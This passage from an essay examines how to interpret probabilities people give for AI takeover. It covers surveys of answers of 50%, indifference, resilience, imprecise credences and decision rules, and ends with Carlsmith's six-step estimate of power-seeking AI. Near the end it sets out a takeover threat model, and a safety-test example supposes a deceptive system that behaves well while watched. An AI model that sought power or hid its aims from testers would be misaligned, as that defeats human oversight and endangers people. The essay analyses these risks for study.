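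Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, then studied what increases the excess of 50s in a large sample of adolescents and adults. People said 50 less often when asked what percentage of a population would come to harm than when asked about the risk to one individual. Children, less educated adults and people who are bad with numbers said it more often. Respondents in general also said it more often when they felt they had little control over the event.

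Interviewers usually ask for a P(doom) under conditions that encourage extra answers of 50 per cent. The question is open-ended and concerns a single event that few people feel able to control. Interviewers can't ask about a population instead, because there is only one humanity. But most people who publish a P(doom) are good with numbers, so an answer of 50 per cent from one of them is less likely to mean "I don't know" than the same answer from a member of the public.

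### Telling the two fifties apart

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know. Those who had answered 50 per cent were more likely than the rest to say they didn't know. The chances given by people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to their age, their illnesses and their visits to specialists.

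A later version of the follow-up question listed "I actually have no idea about the chances" and "No one can know the chances" as separate explanations, along with two kinds of good estimate. Hinton's reply to the BBC about the 10% figure would have fitted one of the first two explanations and one of the two kinds of estimate.

Numbers other than 50 can be just as uninformative. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, used American survey data from 1999 to 2001 on what a $1,000 investment in shares would be worth in a year. Respondents gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, then the probability that the investment would exceed various amounts. Someone who gives $600 as the lowest value should be nearly certain that the investment will be worth more than $500. If they say 50%, the number probably doesn't express a belief. By a cautious version of this test,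 at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. But at least 30% of the uninformative answers were other numbers, mainly multiples of five or ten. Gouret therefore criticised the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of Americans, for asking only the people who said 50 whether they were unsure.

Interviewers could use a similar test for takeover. They could ask for the probability of takeover by 2030, by 2100, and by 2100 with most people dead. Someone who answers 50% to all three implies that a takeover that hasn't happened by 2030 won't happen this century, and that any takeover will kill most people. She may believe this, but more likely she is using 50% to mean "I don't know". Asking her for the probability of *no* takeover wouldn't show which she means, because she would say 50% in either case and the two answers would add up to 100%.

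Researchers still disagree about how many answers of 50 mean "I don't know". Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, modelled answers from the Health and Retirement Study and found that rounding could explain almost all the 50s on three of four questions. A person who believes about 45% and rounds it to 50 is still giving information. However, showing that rounding could produce the 50s doesn't prove that respondents were rounding, and Gouret's test detects contradictions in people's answers. The share of 50s that mean "I don't know" probably varies a good deal with the question.

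A visible scale reduces the problem, although by less than the early studies suggested. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked 5,366 Dutch adults eighteen questions, most of them about health. Some typed a percentage and others clicked on a line from 0 to 100. The share of answers at exactly 50 was 10 percentage points lower on the line. But the computer recorded clicks to two decimal places, so a person aiming for 50 could easily hit 50.37. Rounding all answers to whole numbers shrank the difference to 4 points. Answers on the line were about as closely related to people's health and behaviour as typed ones, or slightly more so, which suggests that people who would otherwise have typed 50 weren't just clicking at random.

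Researchers can also correct answers they have already collected. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) developed two ways to estimate how many people would have answered 50 if they had been shown a scale, and to spread the surplus 50s over the other answers. They applied both to experts' judgements about polluted groundwater. Such a correction may fix the overall distribution of answers, but it cannot identify which experts meant 50%.

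Letting people answer "don't know" in a survey can change the average answer. In an experiment with 960 people, described in *Don't know responding and estimates of perceived risk*, between 3.5% and 12.7% of answers were "don't know" when that option was offered, depending on the question. People also reported a higher average risk for themselves than when the option was missing. A survey that requires a number from everyone may therefore get a different average, and some of the numbers may come from people who don't know.

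### Why ignorance doesn't justify a half

The *principle of indifference* gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. A person with no idea whether AI will take over might use it to defend 50%, but the result depends on how she divides the possibilities. If she lists only takeover and no takeover, each gets 1/2. If she lists three possibilities (AI never becomes capable of taking over, it becomes capable and people keep control, or it becomes capable and takes over), takeover gets 1/3. If she divides "people keep control" into control by governments and control by companies, takeover falls to 1/4. If she then divides takeover according to whether most people survive it, takeover covers two of the five possibilities and rises to 2/5.

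Suppose someone answers 1/2 to every yes-or-no question she knows nothing about. She has no idea whether there will be a takeover that kills most people, a takeover that spares most people, or no takeover. If she gives each of these 1/2, her credences add up to 150%, and a dealer can sell her a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses her money whatever happens.

The problem is much older than the debate about AI. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. Someone who knows nothing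 else may think there is a 1/2 chance that the next cube's side is 1 cm or less. But the faces have areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and a 1 cm cube has a face of 1 square centimetre, so treating all areas as equally likely gives 1/4, and treating all volumes as equally likely gives 1/8.

A similar thing happens with takeover when a person tries to be ignorant about the rate of risk. Suppose she knows only that the yearly risk is constant and lies between 0 and 2%. If she spreads her belief evenly over that range, there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk is below 1%. She could instead spread her belief evenly over the risk for the whole century, which ranges from 0 to 86.7% and is 63.4% when the yearly risk is 1%. The chance that the yearly risk is below 1% is then 73%, even though she was trying to be equally ignorant both times.

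Keynes, who gave the principle its name, wanted to apply it only to alternatives that can't be divided into further alternatives of the same kind. This works for the faces of a die, but one can always divide takeover further. The philosopher Roger White defends the principle by blaming the people who misapply it. If the evidence supports takeover and no takeover equally, it can't also support takeover, human control and incapable AI equally, because "no takeover" is the last two combined. At least one of these judgements must be wrong. This may well save the principle, but someone with no idea how likely takeover is still can't get a number from it, because she doesn't know which possibilities her evidence supports equally.

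### Two people at 50%

People can also arrive at 50% after studying a lot of evidence, if it balances. Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence from its *weight*, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. He imagined one urn that holds equal numbers of black and white balls and another that holds them in unknown proportions. He put the probability of drawing a white ball at 1/2 for both, but with more weight behind the first. Suppose someone draws three balls from each urn, putting each one back, and all six are white. Her probability that the next ball is white is still 1/2 for the first urn, but Laplace's rule of succession raises it to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, for the second.

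Two people can differ about takeover in the same way. Ruth thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether advanced AI systems turn out to have goals of their own. If they do, she considers takeover 95% likely, and if they don't, 5%. She thinks the two cases are equally likely, so her credence is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 5% = 50%. Daniel thinks the outcome will depend on accidents of politics and timing that nobody can foresee, and he puts takeover at 50% whatever the systems are like.

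An experiment then gives a result that is four times likelier in Ruth's dangerous world than in her safe one. By conditioning, she raises her credence in the dangerous world from 50% to 80%, and her credence in takeover becomes

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%.

If the result had been four times as likely in the safe world as in the other, her estimate would have fallen to 23%. Daniel may accept the same result and learn just as much about which world he is in, but he stays at 50% because he thinks takeover is equally likely in both.

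Daniel's credence has more *resilience*, an idea that the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced in the 1970s. Skyrms took the largest change that any of a given set of discoveries would make to a probability, and subtracted it from 1. If p is a person's credence in a claim X, and E stands for any of the discoveries, then

resilience = 1 − max |p − P(X | E)|.

For the two experimental results, Daniel's resilience is 1 and Ruth's is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. If Ruth could find out for certain which world she is in, her credence would move by 45 points, so her resilience for that discovery is only 0.55. Daniel's credence could move too, since news that AI systems had seized a government would presumably raise it. More weight usually brings more resilience, but not always. Someone who reads a hundred papers and learns from the last one that a decisive experiment will finish next week has more evidence than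 before but a less resilient credence.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between uncertainty that comes from chance and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with two people. Allie and three of her friends each need one more number to win at bingo, and Ellie is a juror who has heard evidence for and against a defendant. Allie can only wait for the draw, whereas the fact Ellie is unsure about is already settled. Daniel's position is like Allie's, and Ruth's is mostly like Ellie's.

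Ruth might sum up her view by saying that there is a 50% probability that the probability of takeover is 95%. Her sentence makes sense, although de Finetti rejected talk of unknown probabilities because he thought a probability is a person's own opinion and not a fact she could be ignorant of. The 95% is a conditional probability, her credence in takeover if AI systems have goals of their own, and the 50% is her credence that they do. It would be much stranger if she were 50% sure that her own present credence was 95%, since she would then be in doubt about her own mind.

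Savage worried that probabilities of probabilities would lead to probabilities of those, and so on for ever. He also saw that averaging over the layers gives a single number. For one bet made today, only that number matters, so Ruth and Daniel should accept the same odds on takeover.

Ruth and Daniel should disagree about the value of research, however. Suppose that takeover counts as a loss of 100, and that a precaution certain to prevent it counts as a loss of 60. At 50% the expected loss from takeover is 50, so neither of them would take the precaution. Now suppose that they could first run an experiment with a 40% chance of an alarming result in the dangerous world and a 10% chance in the safe one. Ruth puts the overall chance of an alarming result at 25%. If she sees one, her probability of takeover will rise to 77%, and she will accept the loss of 60 to avoid an expected loss of 77,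 a gain of 17. Before she knows the result, the experiment is therefore worth 0.25 × 17 = 4.25 to her. It is worth nothing to Daniel, who would decline the precaution whatever the result. Someone whose 50% means "I don't know, but I could find out" therefore has more reason than Daniel to fund research.

### Expecting to be more worried later

Ruth expects the experiment to change her credence, but she can't expect it to make her more worried on average. If the alarming result doesn't appear, which has a probability of 75%, her credence falls to 41%. The average of her possible future credences is 0.25 × 77% + 0.75 × 41% = 50%, which is her current credence. The same holds for anyone who is coherent and plans to learn by conditioning.

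Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) criticises a common way of becoming worried about AI. Carlsmith had noticed that many unworried people became worried when an impressive new model came out, even if they had expected AI to improve. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then far from release, will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her probability of doom today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But she may well say 10%, because GPT-6 is still an abstraction and doesn't frighten her. If she can foresee that she will be at 50% once she has used it, and she trusts that reaction, she already has most of her reasons for worry and should raise her number now.

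Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of about 8% if they build it. He realised he would be "more than 8% scared" around machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

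The rule about averages also limits the chance a coherent person can give to a large change in her own credence. Let p be her credence now and q her probability that it will some day reach x times p. Her future credences have to average p and can't be negative, so q × xp is at most p, and q is at most 1/x. A person at 1% must therefore think it no more than 10% likely that she will ever reach 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad once gave a figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million. At that figure, he could coherently give at most a one in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that would take him to 0.2%. (Thorstad also doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound, which Carlsmith suspects is the bigger disagreement.) By contrast, someone at 50% can give up to a 56% chance to reaching 90% one day, and the same limit applies to falling to 10%.

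People who are waiting for a signal can break the rule without noticing. Suppose a woman says she will keep her probability of AI takeover below one in a thousand until a leading scientific journal publishes the case for AI risk. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and that it would raise her probability above 1%, then her probability should already be above 10% × 1%, or one in a thousand.

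A person can still sometimes foresee that their credence will probably rise. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, suggested the example of a boat on a river. The passenger gives an 80% chance that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that it will kill him if there is one, so his credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. He should expect an 80% chance of seeing no sign and rising to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign and dropping to zero, which average out to his current 8%. Somebody who expects superhuman AI this century and thinks it will probably go well should similarly expect to become slightly more worried as it gets closer. But the example would not justify her reaching 50% once superhuman AI is in sight.

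The argument also fails if the later self is a worse judge. A man who is afraid of flying knows that he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane, but he shouldn't adopt that opinion in advance. Van Fraassen proposed a general rule, called *reflection*, that people should defer to the credences they expect to have. Critics replied with cases in which a person expects to forget something or to take a drug that distorts her judgement. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI, because that self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. A sceptic could say that alarm at an impressive demonstration is more like a fear of flying, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which of them is right.

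Both credences also have to be about the same event. If someone estimates the chance of takeover "within ten years" every January, each estimate covers a different ten-year period. She can expect her estimates to rise as powerful AI gets closer without having any reason to raise this year's.

Real people also lack the single, orderly set of beliefs that the rule assumes. Carlsmith imagines someone who, pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40. It would be silly to conclude that she had received astonishing evidence in between. He advises anyone whose old estimate of AI risk now looks far too low to say "oops" and adopt a better one, without keeping the new estimate low to make the old one look reasonable.

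He also finds that his own worry comes and goes, much as Christiano's number varies by the day. A commenter on the essay calculated that someone with coherent beliefs whose estimate is 20% should see less than a 0.5% chance of it rising to 30% and falling back ten times, so regular swings can't all be responses to evidence. Grace thinks they happen because people can keep only some of their evidence in mind at once, and different parts seem important on different days. If she is right, people who want to know their own credence should ask themselves on several days.

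## Would a range be more accurate than a single number?

People whose worry comes and goes might prefer to report a range. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, had earlier put his P(doom) between 10% and 90%, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring 'safety culture'*. The article called this "even more fatalistic" than Hinton's 10% and Yoshua Bengio's 20%, although Leike's range starts at 10%. The reporter apparently read the range as a high number, but it could also mean that Leike had no single number, a state philosophers call an *imprecise credence*.

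### Beliefs without a single number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out the usual model of such a state. The model uses a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function obeys the rules of probability and gives a number to every claim the person has a view about. Philosophers often picture the set as a committee whose members all have precise credences.

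Suppose Clara's credence in AI takeover this century runs from 10% to 90%. One member of her committee gives takeover a probability of 10%, another 90%, and others every value in between. Clara believes whatever all the members agree on. They agree, for example, that takeover this century is at least as likely as takeover by 2050, so she can be sure of that without having a single number for either. When she learns something, every member updates by conditioning.

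If Clara could be sure of collecting the money, she would pay up to $10 for one of de Finetti's tickets that pays $100 if AI takes over, and would sell one for $90 or more. She would neither buy nor sell at prices in between.

Clara has no view about which parts of her range are more plausible, so she isn't spreading her belief over possible values of an unknown risk. If she thought every value from 10% to 90% equally likely to be the true risk, her credence in takeover would be the average, 50%. Her range isn't a confidence interval either. A pollster's 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true figure in 95% of repeated samples, and nobody can take repeated samples of AI takeovers. Levi also distinguished her state from that of someone who has a precise credence but can't work out what it is.

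A range can also describe the opinions of several people. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered the odds of takeover if developers built transformative AI very soon. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put them under 10% or over 90%. That range covers the opinions he found reasonable, and his own estimate could have been a single number inside it.

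Levi thought that a set of probabilities represents a divided group better than an average does. Suppose two advisers agree that a technical failure and a political failure are independent. One gives each failure a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. They put the chance of both failures at 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, or about 28%. But the average probability of each failure is 1/2, so if the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. Under the averaged probabilities, the failures are therefore not independent, although both advisers think they are. Levi argued that one person can be divided in the same way as a group.

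### Why scant evidence might call for a range

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects ranges but gives an example that makes them attractive. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? There are no statistics on such bags and no obvious symmetry, so 54% seems no better supported than 18% or 91%.

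Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce all think that a precise answer here would be a mistake. In their view, even a being with unlimited computing power and the same evidence would be wrong to settle on 54%, because the evidence doesn't support that number better than nearby ones. Levi called such a judgement "unwarranted and arbitrary", and Joyce called imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Knight and Keynes had similar doubts about calculating probabilities for new ventures and distant wars, but a range lets someone with these doubts say more than "we simply do not know".

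Ranges can also arise from precise numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that some AI system will become able to take over, and a 70% chance that some capable system will want to. If she has no idea how the two are related, the chance that both happen could be anywhere from 30% (60% + 70% − 100%) to 60%. She could multiply them and report 42%, which is right if the two are independent, but she has no evidence that they are.

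In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known argument from people's choices. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
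| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, because they like to know the odds. Let r, b and y be someone's probabilities for red, blue and yellow. If she maximises her expected winnings, preferring I to II means r > b. Preferring IV to III means b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. But a person who gives blue a range from 0 to 2/3, and judges each bet by its lowest expected winnings, will make these choices. She values I at $33 and II at nothing, and she values IV at $67 and III at $33.

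Precise credences can differ in resilience, as Ruth's and Daniel's did, but that difference gives someone who maximises her expected winnings no reason to prefer bet I to bet II today. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein question whether the preference is sensible. They trace it to a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has rigged it, which is wise in ordinary life but irrelevant when the urn is honest. Some experiments have also found the pattern to be less common than economists had supposed. Ellsberg's example shows that ranges can make sense of certain choices, but it's weaker evidence that anyone ought to have a range.

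### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have an imprecise credence. Suppose Clara's credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%, and someone offers her two bets, one right after the other.

- **Bet A:** she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

She knows that both offers are coming and that her opinion about the rain won't change between them. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

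If p is the probability of rain, the expected gain in dollars is 15 − 25p from bet A and 25p − 10 from bet B. A person with a precise credence will therefore take A if her credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she will take at least one of them whatever her credence is. Clara's committee is split on both bets. To the member at 10%, bet A is worth $12.50 and bet B is worth −$7.50. To the member at 80%, they are worth −$5 and $10. Neither bet seems compulsory, so Clara may refuse A and then refuse B. But if she had taken both, she would have won $15 on one and lost $10 on the other, gaining $5 whether or not it rained.

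Elga thinks it's obvious that a perfectly rational person wouldn't refuse both bets. A defender of ranges therefore needs a rule that forbids refusing both, and Elga examines several.

If Clara bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45%, she would take both bets. But $45 would then be her exact price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. If her evidence is too vague to support a credence of 45%, it is hard to see how it could support that price.

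She could instead narrow her range when she acts, so that after refusing A her range is 60% to 80% and she is inclined to take B. Elga objects that her choice is no evidence about the weather. By the same rule, a woman who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain.

Refusing A might instead commit Clara to a plan to take B, or refusing both might be irrational as a sequence even though each refusal is permissible. Elga replies by comparing Clara, after she has refused A, with someone who has the same beliefs but was offered only B. Both care only about money and face the same possible gains and losses, so he doesn't see how B could be compulsory for one and optional for the other.

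Elga concludes that rational credences are precise. He doesn't claim that the evidence determines which precise credence to have, so two people could respond rationally to the same evidence with 5% and 50%. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't support any particular P(doom).

### Which premise to reject

Levi accepted that his own theory permits a person to refuse both bets, and he didn't think this made her irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also defend rules that permit it, and reject the premise that a rational person must take at least one bet. It's hard to believe that refusing both is rational for Clara, who knows that both offers are coming and can add up the payoffs. It's easier to believe for someone who is offered the bets a year apart without warning, but Elga's example excludes that case.

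Another reply is that a good rule does forbid refusing both bets. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing whatever has the highest minimum expected value, and Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, also disputes Elga's claim that only precise credences pass his test. Suppose Clara follows the highest-minimum rule and looks ahead. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, whose minimum expected value is −$7.50, and end with nothing. If she takes A, she will also take B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone has a minimum expected value of −$5. She therefore takes both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that this rule escapes his criticism, but added that it has the surprising drawback of sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

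Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that the problem disappears if an imprecise credence is a case of vagueness, like the vagueness of "tall". On one version of this idea, Clara must do whatever is right under every way of making her credence exact. Under each of these, she should take at least one bet, so she definitely should take at least one, although it is indefinite which. This view denies that an option is permissible just because nothing definitely rules it out. But it doesn't settle what she should do when someone offers her A.

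The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions the last step, which infers that the belief is faulty because there is no good rule for acting on it. People who can't rank two careers have similar trouble with sequences of choices, but few would conclude that all careers can be ranked.

Elga accepts that at least one rule passes his test, so his argument has lost its strongest premise. It is still a good warning against considering decisions one at a time. A foundation unsure about takeover might reject one grant because it would do harm if there is no danger of takeover, and another because it would do harm if there is, even when making both grants would certainly do good.

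### When evidence widens a range

Critics also object to how ranges respond to evidence. In a puzzle adapted from Roger White, somebody who knows whether AI will take over paints over both faces of a fair coin, so Clara can't tell which side is heads. He writes the true answer on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side, then tosses the coin. It lands with "takeover" facing up.

Before the toss, every member of Clara's committee gave heads 50%. Now the coin has landed heads if and only if AI will take over, so each member gives heads the same probability as takeover. Those probabilities run from 10% to 90%, so Clara's credence in heads has widened from exactly 50% to that whole range. It would have widened to the same range if the coin had landed with "no takeover" facing up. Philosophers call this *dilation*. White objects that Clara could foresee it, so by the principle of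 reflection she should have had the wide range from the start, even though she knew the coin was fair.

The usual reply is that the two possible results give her the same range but leave her in different states, since heads means takeover in one and no takeover in the other. This seems right, because once "Did it land heads?" and "Will AI take over?" have the same answer, she can't reasonably be more precise about one than the other.

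Dilation does make information less attractive under the highest-minimum rule. Suppose Clara can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin lands heads. Before she looks at the coin, she expects to gain $10. Once she has seen which answer faces up, her minimum expected gain is 10% of $100 minus the $40 price, or −$30, so she will refuse the ticket. She would therefore pay almost $10 not to look.

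Something similar could happen with a safety test. Suppose some of Clara's committee think an AI system is four times as likely to pass if takeover is coming, because a system with something to hide would behave especially well. Others think it is four times as likely to pass if takeover isn't coming. If both views are held at every point in her range, a pass widens it from 10–90% to about 3–97%. A failure widens it just as much if the members are split by the same ratios over how likely a failure is. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explore whether such effects could be avoided by changing the rule for updating or by excluding some sets of probabilities. But if Clara can't tell what a pass means, a wider range may be the honest response, because a precise number would conceal that the test is a poor one for her purposes.

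### When evidence changes nothing

A person can also have a range so wide that it never narrows. Let p be one committee member's credence in takeover, and suppose everyone agrees that some new evidence is k times as likely if takeover is coming as if it isn't. The member's new credence is

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

Someone who starts with a range of 0% to 100% will have the same range after any amount of evidence that falls short of proof. This problem is known as *belief inertia*. It occurs because such evidence never changes a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, and although it changes the probabilities in between, they still fill the whole range.

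Clara's range of 10% to 90% doesn't have this problem. One result that is four times as likely if takeover is coming as if it isn't moves her to about 31–97%, and three such results move her to about 88–99.8%. Even a range of 0.01% to 99.99% would lie wholly above 50% after seven of them. Walley thought it unsurprising that a range expressing complete ignorance never narrows, and recommended starting from a slightly narrower one. Conflicting evidence is a more practical obstacle, since one alarming result and one equally reassuring result would return Clara to 10–90%.

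Inertia makes it hard to say where a range should end. If a person's range must include every credence her evidence doesn't exclude, and nothing excludes 9% or 1%, then her range can't stop at 10%. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, raises this problem for people who defend ranges as a way of respecting the evidence, and *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the dilemma they face. If they keep the extreme values, they can't learn, and if they drop them, they seem to go beyond the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia isn't an issue for a large class of imprecise credences. That is enough to save a range like Clara's, but she still has to explain why it ends at 10% and 90%.

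### Whether to slow AI development

Suppose Clara advises a government that can slow AI development, leave it alone or adopt a half measure. Her range of 10% to 90% now applies to the claim that AI will take over if nobody slows it. A takeover counts as a loss of 100. Slowing development is certain to prevent a takeover but gives up benefits worth 40. The half measure brings a loss of 20 by itself and makes a takeover somewhat less damaging, so the total loss is 80 if one happens.

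| Option | Value if unslowed AI would take over | Value if it wouldn't | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Half measure | −80 | −20 | −26 | −74 |
| Don't slow | −100 | 0 | −10 | −90 |

Slowing is the best option under the highest-minimum rule, because its minimum of −40 is higher than −74 or −90. The bottom of Clara's range doesn't affect this result, which would be the same if her credence ran from 1% to 90% or were exactly 90%. If the value of slowing were −95 instead of −40, it would no longer be the best option under this rule.

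Levi's rule permits any option that is best according to at least one committee member (he added further conditions, which can break ties). Members who put the probability above 40% favour slowing and members who put it below 40% favour leaving development alone, so the rule permits both. It forbids the half measure, which isn't best at any probability.

A third rule, associated with Walley, excludes an option only if a single alternative is better at every probability in the range. Slowing is better than the half measure only above 33%, and not slowing is better than it only below 50%. Neither is better across the whole range, so the rule permits the half measure too.

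Levi's and Walley's rules both allow Clara either to slow development or to leave it alone. They would still allow both if the cost of slowing fell from 40 to 39, although that small improvement would lead someone who had been indifferent to choose slowing. All three rules agree once the whole range is on one side of 40%. They recommend slowing at 45–90% and leaving development alone at 10–30%. To settle her choice, Clara therefore needs evidence that moves her whole range above or below 40%, even if the range stays wide.

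The permissive rules also allow a government to waver and end up worse off. Suppose it completes half of the slowing, at a cost of 20, and then reconsiders. Finishing would cost another 20, which is worthwhile only for members above 20%, so it may stop. If it does, and the first half achieved nothing by itself, the final values are −120 with a takeover and −20 without one. Never starting would have been better by 20 in both cases. Elga's bettor faces the same problem with a bookmaker. Governments can guard against it by planning both stages together, and unlike the bettor they often have reasons to keep to a plan, such as the trust of their allies.

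### Does a decision force a number?

Some people think ranges are pointless because everyone has to act in the end. A government that pays 40 to prevent a loss of 100 behaves as though the risk were at least 40%, however its advisers describe their beliefs. Vasco Grilo favored precise credences in a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. He was replying in part to an argument that people trying to do good impartially have no justification for preferring any action to another. That argument relies on imprecise credences, so it didn't concern him.

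However, a person making a decision has to choose an option, and her choice reveals much less than a number would. Someone at 41% would choose slowing, as would someone at 99%, and so would Clara if she used the highest-minimum rule. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguished being indifferent between two options, which means judging them equally good, from being undecided between them. An undecided person must still do something, but what she does doesn't show that she has reached a judgement.

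If Clara tells a minister 50%, slowing comes out ahead in the table, and he will probably conclude that the evidence favours it too. From a range of 10% to 90%, he would learn that the evidence fits either choice and that slowing would be a precaution. People who prefer single numbers can reply that her 90% is as hard to justify as a 50%, and that it determines the whole recommendation under the highest-minimum rule. This is a fair complaint if she gives no reasons for her range. She could answer it by explaining both ends and adding the number she would act on herself, so that the minister can tell how much of her advice comes from the evidence and how much from caution.

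## How do people arrive at the number?

Clara can explain the two ends of her range only if she knows how she arrived at them. People who publish a probability of AI takeover often don't say how they arrived at it. Some read the arguments and choose a figure that feels right. Others start from past events, multiply the probabilities of several steps, or run a simulation. Many then adjust the result towards what other people think.

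### Judging directly and by analogy

The quickest method is to read the arguments and then judge how likely the conclusion seems. Christiano's figures were best guesses of this kind. The method draws on everything a person knows, including things she couldn't put into words, but nobody else can retrace how she reached her number.

It also works badly for very unlikely events. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the probability that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's figure about 700 times too high. Someone could reach 5% for AI takeover in the same way. Ed's mistake doesn't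 show that 5% is too high for takeover, though, because we only know he is wrong about Yellowstone from the geological record, and takeover has no comparable record.

Past cases can supply a starting figure if people can decide which cases to count, but even plentiful data may not help much. titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which attacks became rarer in a regular way as the death toll rose. If that pattern held up to the death of every human, the chance of a terrorist attack causing extinction in the next fifty years would be 3 in a billion. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. The pattern's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of 10^(1.5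 × 7), or about 30 billion. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and the systems involved were much weaker than the ones people worry about.

Other analogies suggest a danger but not its probability. Some people argue that humans should be as wary of creating superhuman AI as chimpanzees should have been of creating humans. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Humans can also steer AI development, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

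### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, who was then at Open Philanthropy, preferred to divide the argument into steps that readers could dispute separately. His method relies on a rule for conditional probabilities. For three claims A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

and the rule extends to any number of claims.

In the report, Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems with three properties would seek power in ways nobody intended and thereby cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people.

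| Step, supposing the earlier ones are true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems, at a price they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
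| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

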